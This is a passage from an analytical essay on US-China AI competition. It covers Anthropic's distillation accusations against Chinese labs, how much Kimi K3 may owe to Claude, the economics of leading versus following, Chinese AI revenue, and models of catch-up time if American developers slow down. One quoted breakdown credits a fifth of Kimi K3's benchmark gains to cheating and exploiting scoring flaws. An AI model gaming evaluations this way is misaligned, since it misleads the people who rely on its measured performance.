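| Other research computing per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

For each dollar of final training, Z.ai spent about a quarter less than OpenAI on experiments and other research, and MiniMax spent almost two-thirds less. Much of MiniMax's difference comes from an uncertain estimate for its video model, Hailuo, so it is weak evidence that the company skips research. If Epoch AI leaves out Hailuo's final runs, final training's share of MiniMax's R&D spending drops to 12.2 percent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5. That share is probably too low, because the total still includes Hailuo's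 experiments.

These shares are weak evidence of how much research followers save by copying. MiniMax spent about $110 million on research computing other than final runs, while OpenAI spent $4.5 billion. A company could take most of its ideas from OpenAI and still spend most of its small budget testing how to use them.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. The token estimates in this table assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range that Lambert used:

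| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agents, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Agentic coding, use of tools |

Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that MiniMax cared about copying the latest model. Anthropic concluded from this evidence that the rapid advances of these laboratories "depend in significant part" on American models.

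Lambert replied the same day in Interconnects. He thought DeepSeek's use was too small to noticeably affect its next large model, but that the amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve their post-training. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of such data in total. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to Chinese developers' post-training, or that anyone could easily express its effect as months of lag.

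He may be too dismissive about DeepSeek. At the upper estimate, DeepSeek collected nearly as many tokens from Claude as it had used to distill R1 into Qwen. But those Qwen models had much more to learn than DeepSeek's newer models did, and DeepSeek split its requests among several purposes, including grading and the rewriting of politically sensitive answers.

The volume for MiniMax, 325 billion tokens, is only about 1 percent of a pretraining run of 33 trillion tokens, but it is a lot for post-training. Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Even at that price, the tokens would cost about $16 million, much less than MiniMax's $141 million for research computing.

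Beren Millidge's blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* disputes that Chinese developers depend on distillation. Millidge points out that American developers get similar data by paying companies such as Scale and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers could hire Chinese experts, but distilling is cheaper and less trouble. Millidge works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distills, and so has practical experience with distillation and an interest in defending it.

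Millidge also argues that distilled data only give reinforcement learning a start, and that a developer without a teacher could instead have its model attempt each problem many times, train it on the best answers and repeat. DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. It worked, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. This is good evidence that developers can replace distillation, but doing so takes more compute, which Chinese developers lack. Lambert similarly describes access to American models as a way for Chinese companies to get more computing power than their own chips provide.

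Anthropic's *2028* paper went further in May, arguing that a lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible if Washington closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from using American models, both for distillation and as research tools. Compared with a lag of about five months, that would mean the two measures together add roughly 7 to 19 months. Anthropic does not explain how it reached this range or how much of it comes from copying. The paper does cite a former ByteDance researcher, who said that Chinese laboratories distill to avoid investing in their own data.

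American agencies then accused six Chinese companies of distillation on 8 September, and Anthropic has now attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that neither disclosure shows how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

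In July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also described distillation as widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). In September, it called the new allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique, according to a report in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The fact that distillation is common may be a fair defence of the practice, but it does not show that Chinese companies did not distill Claude.

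Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most. Large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own.

### How much of Kimi K3 came from Claude?

Kimi K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, about one time in ten according to a user quoted by thezvi. Lambert thinks these slips come from training on Claude's text, but they cannot show how much ability Kimi K3 gained from it. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling, but researchers said there was no evidence of this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

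Observers also disagree about which model was the teacher. thezvi thought it was probably Claude Fable 5. Lambert considers this unlikely because Fable became public only five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Earlier Claude models are the better guess, since Moonshot needed time to generate data, train on it and then complete its reinforcement learning.

In that later work, according to the research notes *Kimi K3*, Moonshot first trained the model on example answers, then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist versions, and finally distilled these into one model. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, reports that the reinforcement learning used 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model could attempt tasks. Claude's answers could have helped at the beginning, but they could not replace the reinforcement learning.

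Moonshot emphasises network design in explaining K3's improvement over K2. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the company says that K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. One of the new parts, Kimi Delta Attention, greatly reduces the computation needed to process long texts. K3 also has almost three times as many parameters as K2, which explains some of the improvement.

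Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, offered a rough breakdown of K3's performance, which thezvi reproduces:

| Source of the gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Tuning to benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning to common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in the scoring | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| New methods that leading Western models do not already use | 10% |
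| Real gains on unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

Leech assigned only 3 of the 15 percentage points for distillation to imitating Claude's outputs. The other 12 were for using leading models to grade K3's training data or select its answers.

These are guesses, and they divide up K3's unusually large benchmark gains rather than its whole ability. *America First* uses the breakdown to argue that an American slowdown would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but the breakdown is weak support for that argument. A model might owe 15 percent of its latest gains to Claude but a much larger or smaller share of its general ability. Even on Leech's numbers, most of the gains did not come from American models.

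Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the quality of its pretraining was about eight months behind the frontier, and thezvi thought its post-training was closer, partly because of distillation. These two assessments are consistent with distillation helping mainly in post-training.

### What American developers take from Chinese ones

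Copying goes in both directions, as Hsiao (2026) emphasises in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. The American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed this in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), adding that Cursor had done further pretraining and reinforcement learning under a commercial agreement. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, distilled from Kimi K2.5 by using it to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune.

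According to *America First*, American laboratories have also adopted several techniques that Chinese developers pioneered, and these are now central to the design of American models. Two of DeepSeek's best-known inventions are multi-head latent attention and group relative policy optimisation. The first compresses what a model must keep in memory while it processes a long text. The second simplifies reinforcement learning. The model answers each problem several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average, so the developer does not need a second model to predict the scores.

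Chinese developers publish much more about their models than OpenAI or Anthropic do, so this borrowing rarely leads to accusations. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it happens inside closed laboratories. The borrowing does show that Chinese researchers can advance the field without an American example. But a better way to process long texts costs much less to develop than a new kind of model, and reasoning models, the biggest change of recent years, came from OpenAI.

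### How to measure dependence directly

*America First* proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. The cleanest test would be to post-train the same base model twice with the same compute, once on American outputs and once on the best available substitute, such as answers from Chinese experts or open Chinese models, and then compare the results on unpublished benchmarks. If the second run left out the American outputs without replacing them, the test would measure how useful they are, not whether a developer could manage without them. A university could run this test with an open-weight model, although the result might not hold for a model the size of K3.

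If Chinese developers gain much from distillation, then when American companies restrict their models, Chinese progress should slow most in the abilities that developers had been distilling, such as agentic coding, and least in those they had developed alone. Comparing abilities within one company is better than watching the overall lag, because a chip shortage would affect all abilities. The crackdown in late 2026 coincided with pressure from export controls, so a longer overall lag could be due to either.

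Analysis of writing style is less informative. Researchers can compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and Epoch AI notes that such comparisons seem to show DeepSeek switching from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. These comparisons can suggest whose text a developer used, but not what its model learned from it. An auditor with access to training records could at least count the tokens from each source and see at which stage the developer used them. The developer could then repeat that stage without the other models' outputs.

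## Does following pay better than leading?

Copying makes a model cheaper to develop, but a follower misses the months when the leader's new model has no rival and the leader can charge the most. Following pays better when those months are few, when copying saves a lot of money, or when most customers are happy with a cheaper, older model. The leader's extra costs go mainly into research, including failed experiments, some of which a follower can skip.

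### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, two developers compete for a year. The leader spends $12 billion on a new model. The follower spends $3 billion and matches it after six months. If all customers paid the leader's price, they would bring in $4 billion a month after running costs, compared with $1 billion a month at the follower's price.

Half the customers want the best model and pay the leader's price until the follower matches that model. The price then falls to the follower's level, and the two developers share these customers equally. The other half buy from the follower all year, because its older model is good enough for them.

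The leader earns $12 billion in the first six months and $1.5 billion in the second, so it makes a profit of $1.5 billion. The follower earns $7.5 billion and makes $4.5 billion. Following pays better, but changing any one of three assumptions reverses the result:

| Change to the example | Leader's profit ($ billion) | Follower's profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| The lead lasts nine months | 6.75 | 3.75 |
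| Copying costs three-quarters as much as leading | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Three-quarters of customers want the best model | 8.25 | 2.25 |

Let *s* be the share of customers who want the best model and *k* the follower's cost as a fraction of the leader's. The two profits are equal when the lead lasts

$$L = \frac{3(2 - s - k)}{s} \text{ months}$$

With the original figures, the lead would have to last seven and a half months. If three-quarters of customers want the best model, four months are enough. If only a quarter do, the lead would have to last 18 months, which is longer than the model is on sale.

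The follower's costs are low only because someone else has paid for the research, so the two developers cannot both follow. A developer without enough chips may also be unable to lead, however profitable leading would be.

### When a short lead could be decisive

The example treats each year separately. Leading becomes much more valuable if AI speeds up AI research, because this year's lead then helps produce next year's. Suppose the follower needs six months to reach the leader's level, and the leader's better models make its research 25 percent faster than the follower's. If nothing spills over, the follower will need nine months a year later and 12 months the year after. The lead passes the break-even point of seven and a half months after half a year. Spillover counteracts this growth, and so does the leader selling its models to the follower, whose researchers can then use them too.

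Many American developers are counting on such an effect. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission in April that their goal is a general AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect performance to keep rising with more computing, and that superintelligence, an AI better than humans in every field, could then arrive in three to five years. A developer that believes this can rationally accept a loss on every model it sells now.

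A government might also pay for a lead that no company could profit from. Lohn argues that the best models are starting to give a tactical advantage in hacking, and that their developers hold thousands of newly discovered software flaws. A few months with such a list could matter a great deal to an intelligence agency. But Lohn also warns that an American lead in finding flaws could inadvertently give rivals a flood of hacking tools. When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can study it to work out the flaw and then attack everyone who has not installed it.

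Leaders can extend their lead by withholding their best models. Nobody can distill a model without access to it, and Lohn points out that China would have had to steal Claude Mythos Preview to find out what it could do. But a withheld model earns little from customers, so withholding makes most sense for a leader that can use the model internally, for example to do AI research.

### Do leads last?

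Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks technological leads in AI don't last long. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri rejects three assumptions behind the belief that countries should drop safety rules to win the AI race. These are that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down substantially, and that winning makes a country safer.

Against the first, Abiri cites the shrinking gap between the best American and Chinese models:

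| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arena ratings, January 2024 to February 2025 | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge), end of 2023 to end of 2024 | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MATH (competition mathematics), end of 2023 to end of 2024 | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |

These figures exaggerate the change, because percentage gaps in Arena ratings mean little and the other two tests had become too easy for the best models. But the lag on Epoch AI's index, a better measure, is also short, at about five months, so Abiri's conclusion holds on that measure.

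Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) gives a more recent example. In May, Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure hacking, however, and government testers found Kimi K3 far behind in that field, which weakens the example.

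Supporters of racing expect a lead to last because frontier data centres cost billions of dollars, export controls deny rivals the best chips, and customers find it inconvenient to replace a model built into their office software. Abiri replies that falling costs, published research and staff who change employers undo these advantages. Training a model as good as GPT-3, for example, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later, although leaders benefit from the same savings.

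A developer can also stay in the lead even if rivals soon match each of its models. Chinese developers have matched each American model within months, yet American firms have trained every frontier model since 2023 because they have paid to train a better one each time. The leader in the worked example could do the same, since it makes a small profit even when its lead lasts only six months.

Abiri accepts that a short lead could justify the risks if it brought a decisive benefit, such as a way to secure critical infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence. Whether leading is worthwhile therefore depends on what the lead makes possible as well as how long it lasts. For example, a five-month lead in self-improving AI could have a very different value from the same lead in chatbots.

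### Chinese and American revenue

If following paid better, Chinese developers should be doing well commercially. They have many users but far less revenue than the leaders. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* puts the six largest at $11 billion a year together, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives similar estimates from Rhodium Group, an American research firm. The figures are annual recurring revenue, which projects a recent month's revenue over a full year:

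| Developer | Annual recurring revenue ($ billion) | Company valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 34 |
| ByteDance | 4 | |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | |
| Z.ai | 1.8 | 46 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 50 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 to 1 | 163 |

DeepSeek's figure is a range because Rhodium Group estimates $0.5 billion and Epoch AI estimates about $1 billion. The multiple of 163 uses the lower figure. The numbers for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to their models and leave out much of what AI adds to their other businesses. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that the company makes money when customers run its models on its cloud, not from the models themselves.

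Leading clearly brings in more revenue, but it also costs more. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, reports that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train. If so, Chinese and American developers earn about the same per dollar of training, and the Americans just operate on a larger scale. But according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, Chinese companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, around 17 percent of the American total, so they earn less than American companies per dollar invested. This comparison is rough because much of the investment in both countries comes from companies whose AI revenue is not in the table.

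The leaders also have higher profit margins. ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the Rhodium study, puts Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 65 percent. DeepSeek's was about 45 percent, Z.ai's 26 and MiniMax's 18. But gross margins exclude research costs, and Rhodium Group finds that AI revenue falls far short of planned investment in both the United States and China, so the accounts can't yet show which strategy will be more profitable.

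### Why Chinese developers earn so little

Some of the revenue gap comes from publishing model weights rather than from arriving late. Chinese developers often publish theirs, which lets other companies sell the same model. Zhang Yaqi, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, describes an example from Epoch AI's research. On 26 August, Z.ai offered its GLM-5.3 Flash at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and published the weights. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling access to it. By 15 September there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88 percent to 22 percent in 20 days. Total use of the model rose 17 percent over the same period, but the traffic Z.ai handled fell 70 percent.

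DeepSeek loses even more business in this way. By the same account, it receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. Fortune (2026) reported that the five most used models on OpenRouter in mid-July were all Chinese, but this popularity is a poor guide to how much their developers earn.

Consumers don't bring in much money either. About 380 million people a month use ByteDance's Doubao, and 170 million use Alibaba's Qwen app. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's apps had 27.6 million monthly users, of whom 6 percent paid. ChatGPT's share is similar, at 5 percent, but Chinese subscriptions are cheaper. A standard plan for MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8), and a Z.ai chatbot subscription costs 79 yuan ($12), compared with at least $20 for ChatGPT Plus. Chinese developers also have trouble selling abroad. *Chinese AI models are popular.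 But can they make money?* notes that Washington restricted Z.ai's access to American technology in 2025 and that several US states banned DeepSeek from government networks.

A comparison within China avoids most of these differences. ByteDance earned more than Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek, although all three had better models on Epoch AI's index in September. ByteDance probably earned more because it already had a huge audience and a sales force. In China, at least, a company has not needed the best model to earn the most.

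Moonshot's behaviour suggests that a better model brings bargaining power. It published Kimi K3's weights in July under a licence that requires companies selling access to the model to sign a commercial agreement if they earn more than $20 million a year. It is reportedly seeking up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google make from K3 on their clouds. The licence may be hard to enforce, because it is legally unsettled whether anyone owns the copyright in model weights. But a developer with an ordinary open model could hardly ask for such terms, since customers would switch to another model. Kyle Chan told Scientific American that Moonshot can also keep selling subscriptions and direct access after other companies begin hosting K3.

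Some Chinese developers are growing quickly. Z.ai's annual recurring revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to ifeng. The high valuations in the table suggest that investors expect much more growth. Investors may think that followers will become leaders, or that cheap models will win most of the market, but the valuations don't show which.

### What Chinese developers say they want

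Several heads of Chinese companies describe goals that go well beyond following. Zhang Peng, who runs Z.ai, told the columnist Thorbecke that the company's mission had been artificial general intelligence since its founding in 2019. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that general intelligence was only a starting point and the ultimate aim was a superintelligence able to improve itself.

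Such statements are easy to make, and they help a company hire researchers and raise money. But they can conflict with daily business, as they did at Wu's company. *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, which draws on conversations with people in the industry, reports that Wu was pushing to make money from AI and that Justin Lin, the head of Qwen, left after a clash over the company's direction.

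Spending is better evidence, and DeepSeek's suggests that it is trying to build frontier models. The company uses more than 70 percent of its computing power for training, while OpenAI uses only about half of its own for research. Publishing its weights can free scarce chips for research, even if it looks like a bid for popularity, because other companies then provide the chips that serve most users of its models. In October, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, 24 times its annual revenue on Rhodium's estimate. A company content to release cheap copies would probably not need so much. However, DeepSeek is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and shareholders may want products before general intelligence.

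New companies also keep entering the field. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares three recent entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build large models from scratch. The three entrants could have adapted a free model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Their choice to train their own shows that they want more control than copying offers, but a games company can get that control without a frontier model.

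### What the Chinese government wants

Official policy puts much more weight on using AI across the economy, which is the aim of the AI Plus initiative. The latest Five-Year Plan prioritizes "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles, which Chan thinks suits China's strengths in manufacturing and electronics. Robotics is also a main target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

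The same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, above all in chips. State investment reflects this priority. According to ifeng, state funds and related institutions provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, but 47 percent of investment in chips and servers. Banks, mostly state-owned, supplied another 14 percent. Rhodium Group expects any further increase in state investment to go to chips rather than to frontier laboratories.

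This fits a government that wants industrial independence and has little interest in superintelligence, but it would also fit one that wanted superintelligence and knew that chips were the main obstacle. Beijing's restrictions on imported American chips help distinguish between these explanations. According to Lohn, Beijing has apparently accepted shortages to build up domestic suppliers. A government that believed the next year would decide the race would probably have bought as many American chips as it could.

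### Choice or necessity?

Lohn believes that American companies want the most capable AI regardless of cost, while Chinese companies want "to maximize reach" with free models that are good enough for many uses. These models undercut American sales and reduce the influence that the United States would have as the world's main supplier. Lohn warns Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the frontier.

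This strategy has a good chance of working because customers may not need a frontier model for everyday work. A technology chief quoted by Axios compared using one that way to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket, and said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less. Baidu used to keep its models closed but has also started publishing weights, according to Stanford HAI. In the worked example, these companies are betting that the share of customers who want the best model will stay small.

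The opposing view is that Chinese developers follow because they lack chips. Chan attributes China's focus both to shortages of computing and capital and to Beijing's priorities, and says that Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency "largely out of necessity". Epoch AI examined more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese developers and found that the companies still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic chips.

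Recent spending by Chinese companies is good evidence that a chip shortage was holding them back. Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. In 2026 domestic supply rose and access to Nvidia's H200 eased, and Rhodium expects AI investment by 13 listed Chinese companies to grow by 103 percent, compared with 33 percent the year before. Companies that had chosen to spend little would not have responded so strongly. This doesn't show that they wanted the chips for frontier training, since they may use much of the new computing power to serve customers.

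Money could become the next limit. The combined free cash flow (cash left after investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. That of the largest American technology companies fell similarly, from $191 billion to $14 billion, but they raised $163 billion from bonds and other debt in those six months. Chinese AI companies depend more on selling shares and on bank loans, so a fall in the stock market could force them back to cheaper strategies even if they had the chips.

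The companies and the government probably want different things. Some founders would try to lead if they could, but the shortage of chips makes following their best option for now. The government mainly wants AI that is useful to industry and safe from American pressure. It has not tried to stop the founders, but it also has not given them the chips and money that a national race for superintelligence would require.

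### Eight possible worlds

How much China's intentions matter depends on where AI is heading. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, set out a framework for this in the Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI can reach superintelligence or will level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each question has two answers, which gives eight combinations:

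| World | Superintelligence within reach? | Catching up | China racing? | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Mobilise as if for war, tighten export controls, seek a fragile agreement on restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect its lead and slow down for safety if necessary |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Keep racing, mainly to strengthen its defences |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead for defence, or hold back |
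| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Invest steadily in research and spread American systems |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and useful applications |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Compete to spread its systems, perhaps by publishing models |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Compete on adoption, as with earlier technologies such as 5G |

Worlds 1 and 2 differ only in China's aims, but they call for nearly opposite policies. In World 1, the paper considers a new Manhattan Project. In World 2, the United States could slow down on its own and stay ahead. The case for holding back is also stronger in World 4, although China might race in secret. Without superintelligence, a mistake about China's intentions would still be damaging, but the damage would be less likely to be permanent.

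Whether AI developers outside the United States would copy the leaders is hard to answer with a yes or no. Chinese developers' record suggests that developers can easily catch up with the leaders but struggle to overtake them. Sullivan and Feldman recommend assigning probabilities to different scenarios rather than choosing one, which is especially sensible here.

Their question about China has the same problem, since Chinese companies and the government seem to have different aims. Sullivan and Feldman expect the country as a whole to behave roughly as if it were either racing or not racing. Its behaviour today looks closer to not racing, but that depends partly on how near superintelligence appears to be. They think China would probably start racing immediately if the United States reached superintelligence first.

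## What would developers abroad do if US developers slowed down?

If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would probably continue and reach the Americans' level in roughly six to 12 months. After that, they could advance only as fast as their own research allowed. If American developers only slowed down, they might stay ahead indefinitely. Both outcomes would change if the US government also blocked copying, or if China slowed down too.

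### Six months behind, a year to catch up

In Gan's model, a follower's speed is *a* + *δG*, its own research plus spillover. How long it needs to catch up with a halted leader depends heavily on *u* = *δG*/*a*, which compares the progress it gets from spillover with the progress it makes by itself on the day of the halt. A follower that was keeping pace had a lag of *G*/(*a* + *δG*) months, the time it needed to cover the gap at its old speed. Dividing the catch-up time, ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, by the lag leaves only *u*:

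$$\frac{\text{catch-up time}}{\text{lag}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, the ratio is 2, and *u* has to be about 3.9. Spillover then supplies 3.9 of every 4.9 units of progress, or about 80 percent, and closes 13 percent of the gap each month. The follower's approach looks like this:

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap, in months of progress at the old speed | Follower's speed, compared with before |
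|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

If spillover also stopped on the day of the halt, the follower would need about 29 months to close the whole gap at a fifth of its old speed. In Gan's fuller model, where a developer's research capacity doubles every year as chips accumulate, the same follower would need about 20 months.

### Where the 12 months comes from

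The 12 months is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and no leader has ever halted for long enough to test it. The 80 percent is therefore inferred, not measured, and it changes a lot with the lag:

| Lag | Spillover share, if catching up takes 12 months | Catch-up time without spillover | Catch-up time, if spillover supplies 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 67 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 29 months | 12 months |
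| 8 months | 58% | 19 months | 16 months |

The middle columns oddly imply that the closer a follower is to the leader, the less capable it would be alone. This is because the 12 months stays fixed while the lag shrinks. A closer follower would more plausibly need less time, as in the last column.

This matters because the lag may now be short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, shortly after a press report had warned that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. If Moonshot took 12 months to close that 93-day gap, spillover would have to supply 98 percent of its progress, which is hard to believe of a company that designs new kinds of network. If spillover supplied 80 percent, Moonshot would catch up in about six months.

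Gan also tried followers that do more of their own research. In each case the follower starts six months behind, and chips keep accumulating:

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's at equal capability | Share of progress from spillover | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 71% | None | 6.0 |
| 100% | None | 4.4 |

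Estimates by Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, point to the lower half of this table. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold computing advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The Chinese laboratory's own research would then run at 53 percent of the American speed. In Gan's model, spillover would supply only a quarter of the Chinese laboratory's progress, and the laboratory would catch up in about seven months.

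The follower would need 12 months only if it did as little research as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its own chips. Chinese laboratories may get less research out of each chip, since Huawei's chips are slow at training and American companies attract many of the best researchers. But those handicaps would have to be enormous to make 29 percent of the leader's computing power equivalent to 1.7 percent, so 12 months is probably near the top of the plausible range.

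A follower might also change its plans once the leader stopped. If it doubled its research speed that day, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of eight months instead of 12. If it halved its effort, catching up would take 16 months. Gan assumes that doubling the speed takes four times the computing power.

China could get that much computing power by pooling many companies' chips in one project. The AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's advanced computing power, compared with Google's 15 percent, and argued that China could catch up or even lead by concentrating its chips better than the United States does. With ten times as much computing power, Gan's follower would do research about three times as fast and catch up in six months. It would first have to get different manufacturers' chips to work together.

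### How slowly could the leader go?

A leader that keeps moving also keeps giving the follower new things to copy. If the leader advances at a steady speed *ν*, the gap drifts towards

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

When *ν* is at least as large as *a*, the gap never closes. When *ν* is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes.

The next table applies this rule to two followers that start six months behind, one with Gan's 80 percent dependence and one with the 25 percent implied by Parrack's estimates. It gives the lead in months of progress at the old speed and leaves out growth in computing power.

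| Leader's speed, compared with before | Spillover supplies 80% | Spillover supplies 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Lead shrinks towards 4.1 months | Lead shrinks towards zero |
| 50% | Lead shrinks towards 2.2 months | Follower overtakes after 17 months |
| 25% | Lead shrinks towards 0.4 months | Follower overtakes after 10 months |
| 10% | Follower overtakes after 16 months | Follower overtakes after 8 months |
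| Halt | Follower overtakes after 12 months | Follower overtakes after 7 months |

The difference between the two followers is only five months for a short halt, but it determines who ends up ahead after a long slowdown to half speed. Even a leader that stays ahead would have less time to halt in a later emergency, because its lead would be smaller. At half speed against the more dependent follower, it could eventually halt for only about seven months before losing its lead, compared with 12 at the start.

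Gan's leader normally uses half of its computing power to make models more capable. At the minimum speed that keeps its lead, it would use only 0.86 percent, or about 14 percent with Parrack's ratio.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes something close to this. It would limit this kind of research to 15 percent of each company's computing power. The paper estimates that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. An American laboratory at the limit would have about as much computing power for research as a Chinese one that devoted half of its chips to it. If the Chinese laboratory devoted 70 percent, the American one would need 20 percent to match it.

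### If only the United States slows down

Anthropic's chief executive supports much milder measures. In September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each AI company, agreed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. It also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop the next one.

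Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time such measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, and the figures are medians from its forecasting model, with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying out | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
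| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland thinks this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues. A follower five months behind could not overtake the leader during a two-month delay, even if it copied nothing. The longer delay, of up to five months, could eliminate the lead if Chinese developers were fully independent.

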